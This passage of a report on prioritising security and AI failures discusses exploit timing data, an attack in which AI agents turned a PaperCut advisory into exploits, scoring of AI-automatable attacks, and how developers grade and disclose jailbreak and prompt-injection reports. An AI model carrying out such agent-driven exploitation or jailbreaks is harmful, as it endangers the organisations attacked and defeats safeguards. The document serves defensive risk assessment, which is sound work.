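The monthly risk might well fall as newer models make the old one less useful to attackers, so 11% may be too high. But 11% is still a better starting point than 0.2% for a decision the developer can't reverse. Theft of the weights has the same effect as releasing them, and Anthropic's recommendations cover stolen weights too.

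### How quickly attackers exploit new flaws

A low ranking is also less safe if attackers are getting faster. The best data on this come from software, and they are mixed. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) used the security company VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which is larger than CISA's. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarised investigations by Google's security company Mandiant. Greig (2026), writing for The Record, reported counts from Google's Threat Intelligence Group, and the security company Rapid7 (2026) counted severe new flaws.

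| Measure | Source | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws attacked by the day their CVE appeared | Garrity | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% (first half of 2026) |
| Median time from CVE to listing as exploited | Garrity | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, per half-year | Garrity | 194 (2025) | about 200 (2026) |
| Average time from patch to exploitation | Kutscher | | −7 days (2025) |
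| Exploited flaws in Google's count | Greig | 127 (all of 2025) | 141 (January to August 2026) |
| New flaws with CVSS 7 or more that attackers exploited | Rapid7 | 71 (2024) | 146 (2025) |

On average, attackers exploited flaws a week before the patch (−7 days). The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. But a few very early attacks can greatly change an average. If attackers exploited nine flaws 10 days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it, the average would also be −7 days.

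VulnCheck's median may partly reflect the growing number of flaws. The number of new CVEs rose 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Attackers therefore had more new flaws to choose from, and the median could fall even if they worked no faster. The share of flaws attacked by publication day was 23.6% in 2024, almost the same as in early 2026, which suggests the higher 2025 figure may have been a fluctuation.

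The number of exploited flaws grew by only 10% over the same six months. For every 100 CVEs published, VulnCheck added 1.4 exploited flaws to its list, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023. A larger share of new flaws may never be exploited, which makes likelihood more useful for ranking. Some attacks on recent flaws will be discovered later, so the ratio could still rise.

### Exploits written with AI

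AI makes it easier to produce exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for flaws published in 2025. It linked much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which was misleading or didn't work. This could weaken one of the best predictors of attacks, since EPSS relies heavily on whether exploit code is public.

Until recently, AI had little visible effect on break-ins. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 to ordinary human and system failures. Flaws that people found with AI also don't seem to be especially dangerous. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, roughly the same rate as for all flaws.

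Google's researchers attribute the 2026 increase mainly to the rapid use of high-risk exploits, not to a surge in flaws that vendors didn't know about. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software versions and work out what a patch fixed. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported in November that Google had found an AI framework designed to do this.

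An attack on the print-management program PaperCut shows how quickly AI agents can help turn a security advisory into a working exploit. PaperCut published the advisory on 27 August 2026. According to the security company GreyNoise, an attacker using AI agents downloaded it four days later, along with the program's old and new versions. The agents compared the two versions, then wrote and tested exploits. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker could run code on a real victim's server.

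The next day, hundreds of agents began attacking other servers and broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually compromised at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations. They gained full control of the wider network at only 12 of those organisations, so ordinary defences may have limited the damage.

A team that ranked the PaperCut flaws low on 27 August because it had seen no attacks would have had four days to reconsider. CISA's BOD 26-04 would have allowed three days to fix an exposed flaw of this kind if attackers could automate the exploit, and 14 days if they could not. Most organisations take much longer. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) gives a median of 87 days to patch a known exploited flaw.

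Attackers may sometimes find an exploit without the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose agents found one from only a rough idea of the flaw, before a public patch existed. Meserole expects cheap automation to make small water, health care and local government organisations more attractive targets, although skilled attackers once had little reason to bother with them.

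The calculation for uncertain probabilities also covers this kind of change. If a failure has a 0.1% chance of exploitation this month, but there is a 10% chance that somebody will release a tool that raises it to 20%, the average probability is again about 2%. For a jailbreak, the tool could be a paragraph on a public forum. The risk is greatest when the repair takes months, as retraining a model can, because a team that starts after the tool appears may not finish in time.

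### Scoring how easily AI could automate an attack

Mehra, Aßmuth and Prieß (2025), in *Graph of Effort*, propose a way to identify software flaws that AI could make easier to exploit. They divide an attack into four steps: finding victims, preparing the malicious code, delivering it and activating it. For each step, an analyst asks up to three questions and stops at the first "yes":

- Does an AI tool or other automation for this step already exist? If so, the score is 0.
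- Is there a dataset or training setup that the attacker could use to train a model? If so, the score is 1.
- Could the attacker generate training data automatically? If so, the score is 2. If not, it is 3.

The flaw's overall score is the lowest score of any step, and analysts can skip steps that don't seem relevant. A low score means using AI would take little effort.

One worked example is CVE-2025-1156, a flaw in the login page of a service-desk program. Finding victims scores 2 because the attacker would have to collect pictures or code from login pages and train a model to recognise the program. Writing and sending the malicious request each score 0 because a language model can already help with them. Activation isn't needed, so the overall score is 0.

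Taking the minimum is a mistake here because the attacker must complete every necessary step. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack trees, the hardest necessary step sets the limit, which would give this flaw a 2. With the minimum, a flaw scores 0 whenever a language model can help with any one step, which is probably true of most flaws that attackers can reach over the internet.

The option to skip steps also makes the score unreliable. The other example, CVE-2024-30384, lets someone with local access crash a network switch by entering a particular command. Mehra and colleagues give it a 3 because finding a victim is hard, and they skip the exploitation step because a simple script would suit it better than AI. But under their rules, easy scripting counts as existing automation and scores 0, so including that step would change the overall score from 3 to 0.

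The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested its method against real attacks. The method also assumes that attackers need to train specialised models, but the PaperCut attacker's agents could handle most of the work with a general-purpose one. A team could keep the method's first question, "Can an available agent do this today?", and ask it about every step an attack requires. When only one step still needs a skilled person, the team should rank the failure low only if it expects that step to stay difficult until the next review.

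### Do attackers move to what defenders leave open?

There is good evidence that attackers adapt to defences. Kutscher reports that email phishing fell to 6% of intrusions in 2025 as automated controls improved, while telephone phishing rose to 11%. Espionage groups targeted routers and similar devices that usually lack the monitoring software found on ordinary computers. In some networks, the PaperCut attacker also used two flaws from 2021 that the victims had never patched.

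Attackers may choose AI models in a similar way. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker who used several AI platforms but relied mainly on a DeepSeek model for the attack itself. The PaperCut attacker also used a DeepSeek model. Weaker safeguards could explain these choices, but so could price or convenience.

Attackers seem more likely to try what is easy and move on when it stops working than to look up defenders' rankings and choose flaws with low scores. The evidence above does not show them using rankings this way. The EPSS developers knew of no such case in 2023, and their sensors show attackers returning to the same flaws for long periods.

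Even that simple adaptation can reduce the value of a fix. Suppose an attacker can get an agent to leak documents in three ways, which cost $50, $60 and $5,000. Fixing only the cheapest raises the attacker's cost by $10, so the number of leaks may hardly change. Fixing the two cheapest raises the cost to $5,000. The team should estimate how much risk would remain after the attacker switches, and treat the two cheap routes as one item in the queue.

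Attackers can adapt to a severity ranking as easily as to a likelihood ranking, so adaptation is no reason to prefer severity scores. If a team always fixes the most severe failures first, attackers can move to the moderate ones it leaves open.

### When to use a floor, a separate track or an upper bound

Ranking by severity also has a known cost, since the strict CVSS rule in the December 2022 test missed two thirds of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit. A team can avoid most of that cost by ranking ordinary failures by expected loss and using severity only where likelihood is inadequate:

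| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| The organisation could recover from the harm, and it has incident counts or attack records | Rank by expected loss |
| The best guess is low, but the true probability could plausibly be much higher | Use the average probability, and investigate before starting a long repair |
| Nobody can estimate the probability, but a quick restriction would limit the harm | Act on an upper bound until there is better evidence |
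| The harm would be ruinous or irreversible, and there is a plausible way for it to happen | Set a floor, a minimum priority that a low probability can't reduce |
| Several failures meet the floor, and their repairs need months or specialist staff | Put them on a separate track with its own budget |

A floor might require the company to put some protection in place within 14 days, though not necessarily a full repair, for any failure that could cost more than $10 million. If an attack works only for someone who has stolen a model's weights, protecting the weights may be enough. The dollar threshold has to be high enough that few failures meet it, or the company will be ranking by severity again.

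A separate track for catastrophic failures suits an AI developer better than a small company that only deploys a chatbot. A developer with 100 engineer-days a month could reserve 20 for this track, so that a run of urgent minor problems doesn't postpone the work indefinitely. Within the track, if two failures could do equal harm and take equal work to fix, the team should still use likelihood and start with the one that needs fewer unlikely steps.

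Upper bounds on failure rates are best used to justify temporary measures, since a high bound may reflect only a lack of testing. Suppose an agent might be able to approve its own payments, and the team has run only 300 tests without seeing it happen. By the rule of three, the upper bound is 1%. The team could immediately require human approval for payments, then remove the requirement if 30,000 realistic tests also show no failures, which would lower the bound to 0.01%. It should choose the number of tests before they begin, based on how many payments the agent makes and how large they are.

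## Checking the ranking against events and revising it

A ranked list is a set of forecasts, so a team can compare it with what happens later. For a fair comparison, the team has to save the list beforehand, decide what will count as an incident, and allow for how its own work affects the results.

### Freezing the scores

On a chosen date, the team saves a read-only copy of the list. Each entry has a rank, a forecast probability, the period the forecast covers, and the version of the system. The team also writes down what will count as an incident and where it will look for them.

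Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* and recommend that researchers similarly train models on earlier records and test them on later ones. They also warn that whether a flaw counts as exploited depends on how long researchers watch it. For example, if someone first exploits a failure on day 100, a forecast that exploitation was unlikely looks right in a 90-day test but wrong in a 180-day one.

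The team keeps a frozen copy of the ranking while it revises its working list. Without the frozen copy, a failure that the team moved to first place the day after an incident would look like a successful prediction.

### Forty failures and five incidents

Suppose a company ranks 40 failures by the chance that each will cause at least one incident in the next 90 days. It freezes the list on 1 September and, to keep the example simple, fixes nothing. By the end of November, five of the 40 have caused incidents:

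| Rank | Forecast for each failure | Expected number with incidents | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 20% | 2.0 | 3 |
| 11–20 | 8% | 0.8 | 1 |
| 21–40 | 1% | 0.2 | 1 |
| All 40 | | 3.0 | 5 |

If the company has time to fix ten failures a quarter, its rule selects the top ten. Effort is 10 out of 40 (25%), coverage is 3 out of 5 (60%) and efficiency is 3 out of 10 (30%). Coverage is 2.4 times the average for a random choice of ten.

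That result looks good, but the sample is very small. The 95% range runs from about 15% to 95% for coverage and from about 7% to 65% for efficiency. A random order would put at least three of the five incidents in the top ten about 9% of the time. That figure would be 1% with one more incident in the top ten and 37% with one fewer, so the verdict on the ranking depends heavily on a single incident.

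The calibration check is just as weak. The company expected three failures to cause incidents and five did, but even if its forecasts were exactly right, five or more would do so about 17% of the time. The incident among the bottom 20 is not very surprising either, since the forecasts implied an 18% chance of at least one.

Comparing two rankings is harder still. Suppose the likelihood ranking would have caught three of the five incidents and a severity ranking would have caught two, including one that both caught. The rankings disagree about three incidents, and the likelihood ranking caught two of those. That is no stronger evidence for the likelihood ranking than two heads in three tosses would be for a biased coin.

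To measure 60% coverage to within 10 percentage points, the company would need about 92 failures with incidents. At five a quarter, that would take more than four years. It could reach that number sooner by pooling results across products or counting blocked attempts as well as successful ones. Until then, it will learn more from investigating the two misses. If the incident in the bottom 20 happened because somebody had connected the system to incoming email without telling the team, the company needs a better way to track changes, and adjusting the formula won't help.

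The company can run two further checks with the same data. If the list is ordered by expected loss, the company should also calculate how much of the actual loss came from the top ten. If three incidents from the top ten cost $10,000 each and two from outside it cost $200,000 each, coverage would be 60% by count but only 7% by loss. The company should also count incidents from failures that were never on the list, because even a good ranking can't include failures that the search didn't find.

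### Fixed, unseen and closely watched failures

In practice the company would fix its top ten failures. If it had done so on the first day, the three incidents involving those failures could not have happened. The record would show only the two incidents outside the top ten, so coverage would be zero even though the ranking had helped prevent three incidents.

One correction is to count each failure only for the time it was open. A 20% chance over 90 days, spread evenly, is a 7% chance over the first 30, so a failure fixed after 30 days should count as a 7% forecast. The company can also keep logging attempts after the fix, much as sensors record attacks on software the target has already patched. If several failures are nearly tied and there is time to fix only half, it can choose which ones to fix at random, then compare the two halves. It shouldn't do this with failures that could cause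 serious harm.

Dates of fixes can be missing too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's programme for finding flaws in important software with its Mythos Preview model, says it probably undercounts patches because some developers fix flaws without announcing the fix.

The company's records leave out any exploitation that nobody detects. The company can estimate how much it misses by staging harmless attacks on its own systems. If its monitoring detects 12 of 20, it probably misses about 40% of similar real attacks. It can also estimate how many exploited failures it has missed by comparing two sources. Suppose it knows of five exploited failures. Monitoring found four of them and customers reported three, so two appear in both groups. If the sources are independent, the estimated total is 4 × 3 / 2 = 6, so the company has probably missed one. The true number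 could be higher, because both sources tend to pick up the more obvious cases.

The last bias is that people find more where they look harder. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of language models in vulnerability research, the number of CVE records that credit a language model system with finding the flaw grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026. That growth reflects much more searching and is little evidence about whether attackers became more active.

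If a team monitors its top-ranked failures more closely than others, it will get extra reports of them, which will seem to confirm the ranking. To correct for this, the team should divide the number of incidents by the number of conversations reviewed. If reviewers find 10 cases of one failure in 10,000 conversations and 2 cases of another in 1,000, the second is twice as common, although it produced fewer reports. Reviewing a random sample of all traffic also gives low-ranked failures an equal chance of being noticed.

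### Events that call for a new score

A team doesn't have to wait for the end of the quarter to revise its working list. Some events make an estimate out of date immediately:

| Event | What to estimate again |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes the technique | How easily attackers can obtain it, and the number of attempts |
| The system gets a new tool or permission | Harm, and which steps an attack still needs |
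| The developer updates the model | Success rate, by repeating the old tests |
| The system reaches more or different users | Exposure and possible motives |
| A rival model offers the same capability | Capability gain |

The last event usually lowers the score, because Anthropic measures a jailbreak's capability gain against the tools available at the time. Similarly, it aims to block Fable 5 from searching for vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, but treats searches for those that other tools can find as low-risk. The release of a strong rival can therefore move a request from the first category to the second. This applies only to misuse, because an email assistant that leaks invoices harms the victim just as much if rival assistants have the same flaw.

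After a model update, the team should repeat the tests behind the old estimate. If the email agent forwarded the invoices in 12 of 120 attempts before the update and in 3 of 120 after it, the success rate has probably fallen. It may rise again with the next version, so the team should keep the entry and the test.

Scores can also change when attackers get better tools, even if the system stays the same. The research group Epoch AI cites reports from Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks that Mythos Preview could chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits. A team that had left such bugs at the bottom of its list would need to reassess them in combination. Because people will overlook some of these events, every score should have an expiry date.

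### Do people give the same rating twice?

The same person may score a flaw differently the second time, even when nothing about the flaw has changed. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate four flaws each. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave a different severity. If that means they changed at least one of their four ratings, the figure is consistent with each rating having about a one-in-four chance of changing.

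People also disagreed with each other. For a flaw in Google Chrome that an attacker could exploit through a malicious web page, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a malicious document could trigger, about 60% chose local and 40% network. Agreement on the two questions was 0.33 and 0.21, on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers class as poor. For a typical flaw that needs a click and gives full control, choosing local instead of network lowers the base score from 8.8 to 7.8.

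Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had described as troublesome, so people probably agree more on an average question. But the types of flaw they chose were common, and earlier work they cite found a similar problem with a more random selection. In a 2015 study with 384 participants, 38% of ratings differed in severity from the NVD's. Scores also differ between professional databases. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) gives the example of CVE-2023-29578, which the NVD scored 8.8 and the security company Snyk scored 5.5.

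The errors had more to do with unclear questions than with the raters' experience. About 30% of participants had never read the official CVSS documents, which answer some of the disputed questions. An AI team can therefore improve agreement by writing down how to treat recurring hard cases, such as whether a contractor counts as an outsider. It can check the result by having two people independently rate the same 20 failures. If their probabilities often differ threefold, the team shouldn't attach much importance to a 50% difference in expected loss between two failures.

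Ratings can also drift across a whole industry. *SoK* found that the share of CVE records rated High or Critical (a score of 7 or more) rose from 38% in 2023 to 57% between July and October 2026, even among the same set of issuing organisations. New flaws may be worse, or raters may have become stricter. Either way, a rule to fix everything scored 7 or more now selects 50% more flaws from the same number of records.

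### Language models as triagers

Using a language model to rate failures would save a lot of work. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) tested how well four models could answer the SSVC questions for 384 software vulnerabilities. They tried 12 prompt styles and three imaginary organisations (a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre), and ran every query three times, making 165,888 queries in all. A program then put the models' answers through the decision tree. The researchers compared the results with CISA's published answers, except for the question about an organisation's mission, which they had to answer themselves.

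They scored each question with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for perfect answers. The best results were:

| Question | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting the flaw? | 0.79 |
| Can an attacker automate the attack? | 0.66 |
| How much control does the attacker gain? | 0.65 |
| How much does it matter to the mission and public well-being? | 0.43 |

The 0.79 came from Google's Gemini Flash 1.5, prompted to reason step by step. The figure measures how well the model classified existing evidence of exploitation, so it doesn't show that the model could forecast attacks.

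The final decisions were much worse. In the power-plant scenario, agreement with the reference decisions was little better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 to 0.10. Errors on separate questions add up. If the four F1 scores were accuracy rates and the errors were independent, a model would get all four answers right only 15% of the time. This is only a rough explanation, because some wrong answers don't change the decision. All four models also overestimated risk, and three produced more false alarms than correct decisions, so a team that followed their decisions would have had far too many urgent tasks.

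The researchers picked cheap models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now very old. More recent results are better but uneven. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. A month later, Anthropic reported on 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as both real and high or critical.

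The ratings did worst when compared with those of the software's maintainers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* describes 27 of the model's findings that had received CVEs. The model's severity ratings differed from independent scores and the maintainers' ratings in 14 cases, and were too high in 13 of those. Only one of its eight Critical ratings was confirmed. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which manages automated tasks, as Critical, but the maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential.

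Neither the 198 reports nor the 27 CVEs were a random sample, so the model's true accuracy is unclear. But the Temporal case shows that the model can overstate a flaw when it has the source code but no information about how people deploy the program. Overstating every flaw equally would leave the order intact, but this error would have put a minor flaw at the top of the queue.

Ullah and colleagues found no controlled study that compared language models with human analysts on actual triage decisions. For now, a model is most useful for gathering evidence, such as whether a technique is public, and for drafting a rating. Someone who knows the deployment should check the model's answers about permissions and preconditions. The team can freeze the model's ratings alongside its own and later see which were more accurate.

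### When developers grade their own jailbreaks

The people who know a product well often also have an interest in rating its flaws low. In another of the 27 cases, an outside firm rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO as High, but MinIO's maintainers settled on Medium because an attacker would need an important secret key and could only read data. The maintainers may well have been right, but an outsider can't easily tell whether they were.

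In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that the way developers grade jailbreak reports is a serious problem. Developers often use rubrics that the researchers who submit the reports never see. They like to advertise that their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a powerful jailbreak hurts their reputation. Acknowledging a danger in writing could also help someone who later sues them for negligence. The same jailbreak can get a top grade from one developer and little attention from another.

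In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of request. The email included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was automated. One unanswered email doesn't prove that a developer deliberately understates severity, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't measure how often grades are too low. They argue mainly from incentives and experience. Researchers also have incentives, since a higher grade can mean a larger reward and more attention.

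The developer both makes the forecast and judges the outcome, which makes its ranking hard to test. If it rates a jailbreak as minor and later decides that a case of misuse involving that jailbreak wasn't serious, the rating will look correct even if it was wrong.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric detailed enough for an expert in the field to apply. A researcher who disagreed with a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leaders' approval, and published statistics would include the number of times it did so, making habitual undergrading visible.

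For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would accept reports all year and grade them by one standard. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers a limited period to fix the problem before the researcher could publish. It would also pay rewards from a fund that developers pay into, and publish how frequent and severe each model's jailbreaks are and how long they take to fix. FLARE-AI is an early step in this direction.

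### Why developers keep jailbreaks private or out of scope

Developers have good reason for some secrecy, because criminals could use a published jailbreak before anyone fixes it, and in biology the model's answers may themselves be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered vetted researchers $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five dangerous biology questions, and put all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has since made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

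Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They object to non-disclosure agreements that last indefinitely and cover even fixed jailbreaks. These may also stop a researcher from warning a second developer whose model has the same weakness. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix, and tell governments and other affected developers sooner. Anthropic's reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 already doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, although it doesn't pay.

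Many public bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks. When Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025, it said a reward programme was the wrong format for jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google argues that fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines, and asks people to report them through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak or to track a report. They also dispute that fixes always take so long.

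Another reason is that many jailbreaks give an attacker nothing new. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as finding flaws that a free code scanner would find. OpenAI (2026) leaves jailbreaks out of its public safety bounty, for example those that produce rude language or easily searchable information. It may still pay for other flaws if they offer a direct path to harm and have a discrete fix.

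These are reasonable grounds for not paying for every jailbreak, but they don't justify a developer having no proper channel for reporting dangerous ones or keeping its rubric secret. A rubric can describe what counts as severe without revealing how to achieve it, although a biology rubric would need careful wording.

Bounty rules can also distort a developer's picture of its risks. OpenAI's programme accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. An injection that works 10% of the time doesn't qualify, even though an attacker can keep retrying it. A team that ranks failures by what its bounty programme receives should therefore run its own tests for unreliable attacks.

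An independent clearing house would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which thieves would want, and would depend on developers for money and cooperation. A developer can start smaller by giving an outside expert 20 old reports with the original grades removed, under a confidentiality agreement, and publishing how often the expert's grade was higher than the original.
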